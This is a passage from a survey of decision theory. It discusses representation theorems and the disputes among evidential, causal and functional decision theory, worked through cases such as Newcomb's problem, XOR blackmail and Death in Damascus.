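This works only if the multiplying factor stays positive. If her utilities had no upper or lower limit, any such factor would turn negative somewhere, and only one probability function would fit. But unlimited utilities bring back the problem that led Lin to make a pointless trip to trade lottery tickets. A theorist can instead use the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable as evidence alongside her preferences.

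A causal theorist can accept Bolker's theorem, even though it yields EDT's formula and so seems to favour EDT. She can treat the theorem as an account of how welcome a piece of news would be, and deny that one should choose the act that would be the most welcome news. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* similarly distinguishes a framework for describing beliefs and preferences from a rule for choosing acts, and notes that Bolker and Jeffrey's framework also allows causal rules.

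### Preferences under a supposition

Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, wanted to remove EDT's "apparent advantage" altogether. Armendt had already given CDT a foundation, but Joyce thought it still lacked an adequate theorem. His own starts from what the agent finds probable, and what she prefers, when she supposes that something is true. If these judgements satisfy his axioms, the value of an act A is

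V(A) = Σⱼ P(Oⱼ ‖ A) · u(Oⱼ)

Here the Oⱼ are the possible outcomes, u is their utility, and P(Oⱼ ‖ A) is the probability of Oⱼ on the supposition that she does A. The double bar leaves open what kind of supposition this is.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate two kinds of supposition with someone who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if we ask what would happen if she took the $1 instead of the $100, the answer is that she would be $99 poorer. EDT uses the first kind of supposition, and CDT uses the second.

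In Newcomb's problem, supposing evidentially that you one-box makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, while supposing it causally leaves that probability unchanged. Both kinds of supposition produce an ordinary probability function that is certain of the supposed act, so Joyce's theorem can serve, "with proper qualifications", as a foundation for both evidential and causal decision theory. In a line quoted by Yudkowsky and Soares, Joyce says that decision theories are "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". His axioms don't settle which perspective is right, so an evidential theorist and a causal theorist can accept all of them and still choose differently.

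A theorem with more causal content would not settle the matter either. Halpern and Piermont's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making* shows how to recover a person's causal beliefs from her preferences about interventions, which set a variable directly. But its axioms are closely related to standard axioms about counterfactuals. An evidential theorist can accept this as a good way to learn what someone believes about causes and still deny that those beliefs should guide her choice.

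### Whether Joyce's theorem covers FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the constraints on supposition in Joyce's formula as "a free parameter" that EDT, CDT and FDT each set differently. They conclude that Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT as well as EDT and CDT.

Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on the FDT paper, that the choice of supposition is not entirely free. Joyce's theorem assumes that supposing an act keeps the agent's probabilities coherent and makes that act certain. Schwarz argues that FDT's supposition does neither.

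His argument about coherence starts from the fact that mathematics determines a function's output on a given input. When the agent compares two outputs for the same input, at least one is impossible. While considering the impossible one, she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise she could conclude nothing useful. But arithmetic implies that the function does not have that output. She is therefore certain of some truths while rejecting something that follows from them, and no probability function allows this.

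A blackmail case shows the trouble about certainty. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people demands $1 from a victim to keep a ruinous secret. FDT recommends refusing, because if the victim's decision function output refusal, the blackmailer would probably have foreseen it and left her alone. But then she would have had no demand to refuse. So, supposing that FDT recommends refusing, she probably does not refuse.

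Schwarz is right that the theorem, as he describes it, does not cover FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares state it. The blackmail problem is the easier one to repair. In a footnote, they say they would prefer agents to choose policies, which are rules assigning an act to each observation the agent might make. An agent can have the policy "refuse if blackmailed" without ever meeting a blackmailer, so supposing that her function selects it can make it certain that she has it. But the theorem would then rank policies, and FDT's defenders would need a further argument that someone who is already being blackmailed should carry out the best policy when paying would leave her better off. CDT does not need this further argument, because it ranks the acts themselves.

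Coherence is harder to restore. In a small model, the variable for the function's output can be set to any value and everything else still gets ordinary probabilities, because the model leaves out the mathematics that determines the output. An agent who also believed the mathematics would still violate the theorem's conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be contradictory, but this doesn't show that the mathematicians' probabilities obey Joyce's axioms when they do so. Schwarz suggests supposing something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A here". This might restore coherence, but it would replace the supposition that defines FDT.

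The theorem that FDT's proponents borrowed therefore does not give it a foundation, although someone may still prove a theorem with weaker conditions that does. This should not much affect anyone's view of FDT's verdicts, since a theorem compatible with both one-boxing and two-boxing would have supported neither. Schwarz himself says that the lack of a theorem "wouldn't matter too much" if Yudkowsky and Soares had not claimed to have one.

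### From "can be described" to "ought"

Even for the theories that a theorem does cover, the argument from axioms to expected utility has a gap. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can describe her as maximising expected utility, but she may not be doing so. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can also describe a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic. In their main example, Jones has a glass of aged single malt whisky, and drinking it has the highest expected utility given what he actually believes and wants, but he pours it down the sink. If all his choices match those of some possible maximiser, perhaps a puritan, he has broken none of the axioms, even though he has not done what would best serve his wants.

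There is a similar gap with beliefs. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, observes that preferences which fit expected utility also fit beliefs that break the laws of probability. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through his example. Each probability p is replaced with 9p + 1, so that certainty is 10 and impossibility is 1, and the agent weights each utility by her new number minus one. The person with the umbrella now believes in rain to degree 3.7 and in dry weather to degree 7.3. Taking the umbrella is worth 6.3 × (−1) = −6.3 and leaving it is worth 2.7 × (−10) = −27. Every act is now worth nine times its earlier figure, so she makes the same choices as before.

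*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* accepts the reply that 0.3 and 3.7 are the same belief on two scales, like a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, for Zynda's example but not for all of the alternatives. Suppose someone's confidence in each proposition is the square root of the usual probability, so that she is 71% confident that a coin will land heads and equally confident that it will land tails. If she also has Buchak's cautious risk function, r(p) = p², the squaring cancels the square roots, and she chooses exactly as an expected utility maximiser would. Someone else might be 60% confident of rain but care half as much about what happens if it rains, and 1.75 times as much about what happens if it stays dry. Leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × (−5) = −3 to her, and taking it is worth 0.4 × (−1.75) = −0.7, just as before. These people seem to differ in what they believe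 and value, even though their choices would not reveal the difference.

One could close the gap by adding the premise that when someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, the numbers from the theorem describe their real beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise is either unsupported or empty. If it is a claim about psychology, we have no evidence for it, because actual people regularly violate the axioms and we have never studied anyone who doesn't. If it is a definition of "belief" and "desire", then everyone who has beliefs and desires in that sense already maximises expected utility, and there is no point in advising them to do so.

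The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the premise as more plausible and suggests that an agent's real beliefs and desires may be the best explanation of preferences that fit the formula. That may be a good reason to guess that a stranger with such preferences is a maximiser, but it gives Jones, who isn't one, no reason to drink the whisky.

A defender could retreat to saying that we ought to choose as if we were maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this only repeats the starting assumption that our preferences should satisfy the axioms. Part of the confusion may come from conflating two uses of these theorems. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* argues that decision theorists have seldom distinguished measuring a person's beliefs and desires from justifying claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like. The questions about rain and the urn are a sensible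 way to measure a person's belief, provided we already assume that she bets according to her beliefs.

Meacham and Weisberg prefer to defend expected utility the way philosophers defend claims in ethics, partly by checking how well it agrees with considered intuitions about cases. On this approach, verdicts about cases are part of the evidence for the rule, so a theorem could not be a reason to ignore them.

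### Seeing what a formula commits one to

A representation theorem can still be useful to people whom it doesn't compel. *What are axiomatizations good for?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2019) treats such a theorem as an equivalence result: the formula fits exactly those people whose preferences satisfy the axioms. Any evidence against the axioms is therefore equally evidence against the formula, and vice versa. But the axioms may be much easier to judge, which helps theorists see what they are accepting when they adopt the formula. Someone who finds it inhuman to maximise a function when emotions are at stake may have no objection to ranking her options consistently, and may then learn that in simple cases the two are equivalent.

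Axioms can also expose a fault in a decision rule. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people actually choose between risky options. It covered only gambles with very few possible results. Many readers assumed it should be extended by applying a function f to the probability of each result, multiplying by the result's value, and adding up the products. Suppose f(p) = p² and each dollar has a value of 1. Then $100 for certain is worth 100, but an equal chance of $100 or $101 is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25. The rule ranks the certain $100 above a gamble that cannot pay less and may pay more. Peter Fishburn showed that a rule of this form always has some such consequence unless f(p) = p. Tversky and Kahneman later avoided the problem with a formula that weights chances in the same way as Buchak's.

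Gilboa and colleagues call axioms rhetorical devices, meaning this in a good sense, as arguments that would convince the person using them. They add that this kind of persuasion resembles a framing effect, since the same rule can look reasonable in one form and unreasonable in another. If so, one should judge a rule by its formula and the choices it recommends as well as by the appeal of its axioms.

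This use of axioms narrows the dispute between EDT and CDT. If both theories can satisfy Joyce's axioms, arguing about transitivity or the sure-thing principle will not settle which boxes to take, and the two sides should instead argue about how to suppose that one performs an act. It is harder to say where FDT departs from CDT. Schwarz would like to see which of CDT's norms of preference Yudkowsky and Soares reject. A theorem designed for FDT would make those norms explicit, and readers could then judge them one at a time.

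## Simple evidential and causal rules and the clauses added to fix them

EDT and CDT each began with a short rule for supposing that one performs an act. In some cases, each rule gives a verdict that most people find unacceptable, so philosophers have added clauses to both. A clause usually fixes the case its author had in mind, but then someone finds another case where it makes the verdict worse.

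### What makes the two rules simple

Jeffrey's version of EDT needs one probability function and one measure of desirability, both defined over propositions. The agent doesn't have to specify what causes what. The theory is also partition invariant, meaning that it gives the same answer however she divides the possibilities into states.

For example, studying gave the student in the first section a 90% chance of passing, worth 1, and a 10% chance of failing, worth −8, for a total of 0.1. Suppose we split passing into a bare pass, with a 60% chance and a value of 0, and a distinction, with a 30% chance and a value of 3. The total is still 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, because the value of 1 for passing was already the average of the finer possibilities, weighted by their probabilities given that she studies and passes. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, the value EDT gives each act does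 not depend on whether the states describe the contents of the box or the success of the prediction.

CDT works only with certain descriptions of the states, and in Newcomb's problem the states have to be the contents of the box. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) notes that many causal theories require the states to be independent of the acts and each act to have a definite outcome in each state, while EDT requires neither.

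Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, shows how small the formal difference is. Let each Kᵢ be a full description of the factors that the act does not affect, and each Cⱼ a description of factors that it may affect. EDT's formula then becomes

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ | A) · Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) · U(A & Kᵢ & Cⱼ)

Replacing P(Kᵢ | A) with P(Kᵢ) turns this into the version of CDT that the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed. The change removes the condition A from one probability, but it requires first using causation to separate the K's from the C's.

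Other causal theorists represent the causal information differently. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, developing a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker, used the probability of the counterfactual "if she did A, S would obtain". The probability that the opaque box would be full if she took it alone is just the probability that it is full. Pearl's operator serves the same purpose using a graph of causes. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, argues that fixing the problems with the graphical version leads back to more or less the theory of Lewis and Skyrms. These proposals leave open whether "cause" and "counterfactual" are clear enough to use in a decision rule.

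CDT's extra structure gives it a dominance principle. If A is better than B by at least $1,000 under every dependency hypothesis, A's expected utility is higher by at least $1,000, whatever the agent believes, because the same weights P(Kᵢ) apply to both acts. EDT weights the hypotheses differently for different acts, so an act can be better under every hypothesis and still have a lower expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the principle can't be an independent argument for CDT, because anyone can define a kind of dominance that fits their preferred way of supposing acts. By EDT's definition, for example, refusing to smoke "dominates" smoking in the lesion case. They are right that the principle won't convert an evidential theorist, but a causal theorist would still lose it by amending her rule.

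### Paying for good news

The smoking lesion is a poor test of EDT, for the reasons in the first section. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) instead uses a case called XOR blackmail. In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two".

An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000. It also states that the predictor has sent it only because exactly one of these is true:

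- she has no termites and will pay
- she has termites and will not pay

She receives the letter. If she pays, she can be sure that she has no termites, so EDT values paying at −$1,000. If she refuses, she can be sure that she has them, so EDT values refusing at −$1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

We can also compare someone who would pay with someone who would refuse, before any letter arrives. Let q be the chance of termites. The payer receives the letter only when her house is sound, so on average she loses $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − q). The refuser receives it only when she has termites, and loses $1,000,000q on average. Both have termites equally often, so the payer's extra loss is the $1,000(1 − q) she gives the blackmailer on average.

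Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that some readers will be tempted to pay. The temptation is understandable, because among people who have received the letter, payers have lost $1,000 and refusers have lost a million. One-boxers make the same kind of comparison when they point to how rich they are. It is misleading here because a person's willingness to pay affects when she gets a letter but not the state of her house.

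Yudkowsky and Soares add a case in which EDT's advice depends on what the agent already expects to do. She can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she is almost certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had struck her and would be worth about $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so EDT recommends the $1. EDT's formula allows her to start out expecting to take the $1, though an evidential theorist may say that no sensible person would.

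### The tickle defence

In the 1980s Ellery Eells tried to save EDT without adding causation to its rule. He thought an agent who fully knew her own beliefs and desires would already have the evidence that her act seems to provide. This is called the tickle defence, after an imaginary tickle in the little finger that the agent feels if and only if the predictor has filled the box. Once she has felt the tickle, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice.

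Let A be the act, S the state the agent cares about, C the common cause of both, and T the full description of her beliefs and desires.

1. C can influence her act only through her beliefs and desires, so P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
2. She knows T, so its probability is 1 and we can drop it: P(A | C) = P(A | not-C).
3. Independence runs both ways, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A).
4. Only C links the act to the state, so P(S | A) = P(S).

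The weights in EDT's formula are now the same for every act, so EDT agrees with CDT. It recommends smoking in the lesion case and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Eells counted this as a success, since EDT had reached the causal answers more simply. But an evidential theorist who favours one-boxing can't use the defence in the first case and ignore it in the second.

Gallow gives three reasons why the defence won't always work. People may not be able to observe their own beliefs and desires. They may observe them without knowing exactly how these will lead to a choice. EDT is also supposed to evaluate people who choose without reflection and so never acquire the evidence. One could answer all three by restricting EDT to agents who know themselves and deliberate, but the theory would then not apply to most real choices.

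XOR blackmail is a problem even for those ideal agents. The letter is true by stipulation, so if the agent has it and pays, her house is sound, and if she has it and refuses, she has termites. This holds however well she knows her own mind. Step 4 fails because receiving the letter creates a link between her act and the termites that doesn't run through any common cause. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the only way to stop her paying is to make her certain that she won't, which leaves the probabilities given payment undefined.

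### A button and an appointment with Death

Under CDT, the agent should refuse to pay the blackmailer, since paying leaves her $1,000 poorer whether or not there are termites. CDT has difficulty when the act that looks best depends on which act the agent expects to perform.

In 2007 Andy Egan published a case about Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press such a button. Suppose refraining is worth 0, and pressing is worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is. Suppose also that he does not expect to press the button and is 1% confident he is a psychopath, but would be 90% confident if he learned he had pressed it.

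CDT uses the 1%, so pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, and he should press. EDT uses the 90%, so pressing is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89, and he should not. Most people agree with EDT here.

But the causal advice changes as Paul deliberates. Pressing is better than refraining only while his confidence that he is a psychopath is below 1 in 11, and that confidence rises as he becomes more inclined to press. If he decides not to press, his confidence stays at 1%, and pressing looks better again. Schwarz concludes that a causal decision theorist in Paul's position could not settle on either act.

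Gibbard and Harper found the same instability in an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and finds that Death had an appointment with him there. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death is a perfect predictor who has already written down where the agent will be tomorrow. The agent dies if she and Death are in the same city. She values surviving at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000.

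| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

According to EDT, given perfect prediction, staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1,000, so she should stay. CDT gives no stable answer. If she is sure she will stay, she is sure Death will be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better by $999,000. If she is sure she will flee, staying looks better by $1,001,000.

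Cases like this also undermine a natural argument for two-boxing, which Schwarz expresses as the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would make you better off. The principle rules out one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but in Damascus it rules out both cities, because wherever she decides to go, she knows that she would have survived in the other.

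### Choosing what one would still choose afterwards

Jeffrey's remedy for EDT was to add a clause that the agent should choose only ratifiable acts, which are acts she would still prefer on the supposition that she had finally decided on them. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who supposes that she has decided to take only the opaque box already expects the money to be in it, so taking both boxes looks better. The clause therefore gives EDT the causal verdict in that case, but it does not stop EDT from recommending payment in XOR blackmail.

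Causal theorists can use the same clause against pressing the button, because if Paul supposes that he has decided to press, he prefers not to. But he cannot ratify refraining either, and the agent in Damascus can ratify neither city. A rule that permits only ratifiable acts therefore forbids every option in both cases.

A weaker version, lexical ratificationism, gives priority to ratifiable acts and uses another ranking if there are none. It always permits something, but it can make the agent choose a terrible act just because it is stable. Suppose a perfect predictor has set the contents of three boxes. If the prediction was A, box A holds $90, B holds $100 and C is empty. If it was B, A holds $100, B holds $90 and C is empty. If it was C, A and B are empty and C holds $1. If she decides to take A, she would rather have B, and if she decides to take B, she would rather have A. Only C is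 ratifiable, so under this rule she must take $1, even though anyone who takes A or B gets $90. In *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?*, Neuteboom also rejects the lexical rule, using a counterexample from Anil Gupta, and replaces the rule with a two-stage test of ratifiability.

Joyce's proposal builds on Skyrms's model of deliberation. It keeps CDT's formula but restricts when the agent may act on it. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that she will stay in Damascus. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $899,000. As Soares and Levinstein explain, this result is evidence about what she will do, because she regards herself as rational. She should now be more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. She keeps recalculating with her new probabilities until they stop changing.

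That happens when the two acts have the same expected utility. Let s be her probability of staying, which is also her probability that Death is in Damascus.

1. Staying is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − s).
2. Fleeing is worth $1,000,000 × s − $1,000.
3. These are equal when 2,000,000s = 1,001,000, so s = 0.5005.

She ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee, and each act is worth $499,500. Joyce then permits either act, or tossing a coin with any bias. But Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar theory, thinks CDT at this point determines only what she should believe, not what she should do.

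The extra clause stops her from changing her mind forever, but it does not recover the verdict that she should stay and keep the $1,000. If her actions match her final probabilities, she flees almost half the time and dies anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, which would give her a real 50% chance of survival if she let it choose her city. By her causal calculation, using the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, the same as either act without it, so she refuses to pay the dollar. Most people would find it hard to call her refusal rational, since she knows that she will certainly die without the coin.

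Paul's deliberation ends when his confidence that he is a psychopath is 1/11. With the numbers above, that is also his probability of pressing, since 0.9 × 1/11 + 0.01 × 10/11 = 1/11. Pressing is then worth 0, the same as refraining, so Joyce still disagrees with people who think Paul must not press, because he permits either option.

Gallow has a companion case with a benevolent predictor, in which the outcome depends on where deliberation begins. A fairy godmother has left a cake, worth 10, in Aleppo or Damascus, wherever she predicted the agent would go. The agent has a 90% chance of finding the cake if she goes to Damascus and a 60% chance if she goes to Aleppo. Let a be the agent's probability of going to Aleppo. Going there is worth 1 + 5a and going to Damascus is worth 9 − 5a, so Aleppo looks better whenever a is above 80%. An agent who starts at 85% will therefore become more and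 more confident of going to Aleppo, and will end up with a 60% chance of cake when she could have had 90%.

Evidential theorists have also used Skyrms's model. Simon Huttegger combined it with the tickle defence, so that the agent need not know her final beliefs and desires at the outset but learns them by deliberating. This leads EDT to two-box in Newcomb's problem, and Khan shows that it does so regardless of exactly how the tickle operates. Those details do matter in the Damascus case with a penalty for fleeing, where Khan finds that Huttegger's model makes EDT and CDT agree only with further, questionable assumptions.

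### Judging an act by how it compares

Another group of theories uses the evidence that an act provides, but only about how the act compares with its alternatives. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory subtracts a benchmark b(Kᵢ) from the utility of every act in each state, and then takes an average weighted by the probabilities given the act:

Σᵢ P(Kᵢ | A) · [U(A & Kᵢ) − b(Kᵢ)]

The benchmark for a state is the average value of the available acts in that state. In Newcomb's problem it is $1,000,500 when the box is full and $500 when it is empty. Two-boxing is always $500 above the benchmark and one-boxing always $500 below it, so the agent should two-box however strongly one-boxing indicates a full box. Under the same rule, Paul should refrain, because pressing scores −44.5 and refraining −4.45. In Damascus, staying scores −$499,500 and fleeing −$500,500, so the agent should stay. The theory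 gives the popular causal verdict in Newcomb's problem and the popular evidential verdicts in the other two cases.

David Barnett's theory of graded ratifiability compares acts in pairs. The agent supposes that she does A and asks how much better A is than B. She then supposes that she does B and asks how much better B is than A. She should prefer the act with the higher answer. In Damascus, staying is $999,000 worse than fleeing if she supposes that she stays, and fleeing is $1,001,000 worse than staying if she supposes that she flees, so she should stay. When there are only two acts and Wedgwood's rule uses an average as the benchmark, Barnett's rule always agrees with it.

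Barnett's rule can produce cyclic preferences when there are three acts. Gallow describes an agent choosing between boxes P, Q and R, and a predictor who is 80% reliable, with the other two predictions equally likely. If the prediction was P, there is $50 in R; if it was Q, $150 in P; and if it was R, $100 in Q. The other boxes are empty. Barnett's rule ranks P above Q by 115, Q above R by 80, and R above P by 15, so the agent's preferences are not transitive.

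Gallow keeps Barnett's comparisons but treats them as reasons of different strengths. The agent lists them from strongest to weakest and strikes out any that would complete a cycle with those above it. She discards the preference for R over P, which has a strength of 15, and takes P. Unlike CDT's advice, Gallow's does not depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each act. It also stays the same when an option is added that matches an existing one in every way she cares about. When two reasons are equally strong, though, she must decide arbitrarily which to consider first, and this can determine which act she prefers.

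A more serious cost is that the theory sometimes recommends a causally dominated act. To see how this can happen, suppose that a perfect predictor has arranged the following payments:

| | Prediction was A | Prediction was B | Prediction was C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | $1 | $1 | $21 |
| Choose B | $11 | $2 | $1 |
| Choose C | $0 | $0 | $20 |

A pays $1 more than C whatever the prediction was. If A and C were the only options, this would be a small Newcomb problem, and Wedgwood, Barnett and Gallow would all recommend A. But with B available, C beats B by 17, B beats A by 11, and A beats C by only 2. Gallow's procedure strikes out the preference for A over C and recommends C. Wedgwood's also recommends C, because the averages in the three columns are 4, 1 and 14, which give A a score of −3, B 1 and C 6. Adding B therefore switches both recommendations from A, which corresponds to two-boxing,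 to C, which corresponds to one-boxing.

Gallow accepts that the theory recommends dominated acts in some unusual cases, and argues that such acts can look rational when we consider the cases themselves. Someone who would always one-box may agree about this table, since C brings her $20 and A only $1. But a person who rejects one-boxing because it leaves money behind seems to have less reason to agree, since C also leaves money behind.

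Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* treats comparisons between acts like matches in a tournament, and the overall pattern of wins and losses determines which acts are acceptable. The agent can then choose sensibly even when no act beats all the others. But in the table above, each act wins one match and loses one, so a rule that counts only wins and losses must treat all three alike. It cannot exclude C, even though A dominates it.

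These theories are also more complex than the rules they replace. They need both EDT's conditional probabilities and CDT's division between what an act affects and what it does not. They also add a benchmark, a set of pairwise comparisons or a procedure for breaking cycles.

### Voting by future selves

Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, tries to explain why the repairs keep failing. EDT seems wrong in medical versions of Newcomb's problem, such as the smoking lesion, where CDT and benchmark theory seem right. In Egan's cases, Briggs thinks, CDT seems wrong, while EDT and benchmark theory seem right. But benchmark theory also has counterexamples.

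Briggs compares a decision to an election in which the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each act. Each self has chosen its act and has the evidence that the choice provides. The selves all want the same things but have different beliefs about the world, so they may rank the acts differently. A decision rule combines their rankings into one, as a voting rule combines the rankings of voters.

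Briggs then sets out two conditions that any fully adequate decision rule should meet, and proves that no rule can always meet both. The proof uses only the order in which the selves rank the acts, so it also applies to rules that depend on how strongly each self prefers one act to another.

A simple example shows how conflicts of this kind arise. A perfect predictor fills three boxes, X, Y and Z:

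| | Prediction was X | Prediction was Y | Prediction was Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose X | $1 | $2 | $0 |
| Choose Y | $0 | $1 | $2 |
| Choose Z | $2 | $0 | $1 |

The self who has chosen X and the self who has chosen Y both prefer X to Y, so it seems that the agent should too. By the same reasoning, she should prefer Y to Z and Z to X. No transitive ranking can include all three preferences. Voting theorists have known since the eighteenth century that majority preferences can form the same kind of cycle.

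The theorem shows that every decision rule has some unwelcome consequence, including rules that nobody has thought of yet. It does not show that all rules are equally good, since it also applies to the rule of always choosing the act with the lowest expected utility. Someone who wants to amend CDT because of a counterexample therefore also has to argue that the amended rule's counterexamples are less bad.

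### Refusing the amendment

Joyce keeps CDT's formula and rejects the verdict that Paul must not press. He argues that Paul's initial beliefs leave out freely available evidence about what he is likely to choose, which his own calculations provide. Acting on those beliefs would be a mistake, so CDT, as Joyce understands it, never recommends simply pressing at the start. Once Paul has taken the evidence into account, the two acts have the same expected utility, and he has no causal reason to prefer either. Anyone who still thinks that pressing is worse must be counting what it would reveal about him, and causal theorists ignore that kind of information in Newcomb's problem. Joyce can therefore treat the requirement to consider the evidence before acting as part of having the right beliefs, much as Eells did with the tickle. CDT's formula doesn't get any longer, but the agent now needs a theory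 of deliberation before she can use it.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, reaches a similar conclusion about Egan's cases, although he later wrote a book defending EDT. He argues that if the standard Newcomb cases do not refute CDT, Egan's do not either. Paul's act does not affect whether he is a psychopath, just as taking two boxes does not affect what the predictor has put in them. If it is right to ignore the bad news in Newcomb's case, it is hard to see why Paul should heed it in his.

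Gallow answers that two-boxing is better by the same amount however confident the agent is that she will two-box, so her choice gives her no evidence about which act does more good. Paul's choice does give him such evidence, because pressing helps him if he is not a psychopath and kills him if he is. This difference is real, and a causal theorist can consistently treat the two cases differently. But to do so she has to use some of the evidence that her act provides, which her original formula excluded.

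Ahmed defends the simple evidential rule partly by asking whether it ever gives obviously bad advice in realistic situations. According to Schwarz, who reviewed Ahmed's book, the only realistic Newcomb problems Ahmed accepts are prisoner's dilemmas between people who think alike. In these cases, EDT recommends cooperating and CDT recommends defecting, and neither answer is obviously wrong. On this view, XOR blackmail need not trouble an evidential theorist much, because nobody will ever face it. A causal theorist can say the same about Death's appointment book and the button that kills all psychopaths.

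## How functional decision theory is defined and what critics say is missing

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a way to do without such added clauses. They write that it handles the hard cases with "one elegant criterion, similar in form to CDT", without a test of ratifiability or adjustments for particular problems. The criterion is short, but to apply it an agent has to work out how the world would differ if a mathematical function had a different output, and critics doubt that this question has an answer.

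### Supposing a different output

Yudkowsky and Soares call it subjunctive dependence when two physical systems compute the same function and the behaviour of each therefore depends on that function. Their model is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Both will display 7336 because both displays depend on the same sum, although neither calculator affects the other. Soares and Levinstein, in the version of the theory they published in a philosophy journal, write that such systems have identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons". Coincidental similarities don't count as subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

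An agent's decision function takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. The idea is easiest to apply in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact psychological twin. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting because it earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Under FDT, she compares a world where the function they share returns "cooperate" with one where it returns "defect". The twins act alike in both worlds, so she cooperates.

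One of those worlds is impossible, because if the function yields "cooperate" on her inputs, it does so as necessarily as 6288 and 1048 add up to 7336. "If it yielded 'defect', we would each get $1,000" is then a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

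They consider having the agent ask instead how she would do with a different decision function, which is at least possible. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem models her actual function. To keep the prediction consistent with her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

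### A graph in place of a definition

Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally use an operator, "true", that takes any logical sentence and revises the agent's probabilities to describe a scenario in which that sentence is true. Their example is the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false. Both are claims about prime numbers that nobody had proved in 2017. FDT would be easy to define with this operator. The agent would suppose, for each act, that her function yields that act, and she would choose the act with the best expected result.

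They admit that it is "not clear how to define" such an operator, but they think they can manage without it. Pearl's version of CDT doesn't derive the facts about causation either. It takes a graph of causes as an input, so FDT can take a graph that also shows how everything else depends on logical facts. The two rules then look almost the same:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

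FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(F(x) = a))

V, E and "do" mean what they did in the first section. Act is the agent's physical act, Obs is what she observes, x is her actual observation, and F(x) is the output of her decision function on that observation. In the full notation, her probabilities and her graph are also inputs to the function, so the graph contains a variable for the result of a calculation that uses the graph. This is harmless, because she can have a variable for the result without knowing its value.

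CDT and FDT differ in which variable the agent sets and in how she uses an observation. Under CDT, she conditions on the observation, which rules out every possibility that conflicts with what she sees, while under FDT she uses it only to pick which variable to set.

This matters when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor is again right 99% of the time. She put $1,000,000 in the large box only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing it there, would leave the $1,000. The agent sees the million. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, for $1,001,000. Under FDT, the agent compares two outputs of F(full). Let q be the agent's probability of taking both boxes if she saw that the large one was empty.

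- If F(full) is "one box", she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q.
- If F(full) is "both boxes", she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q.

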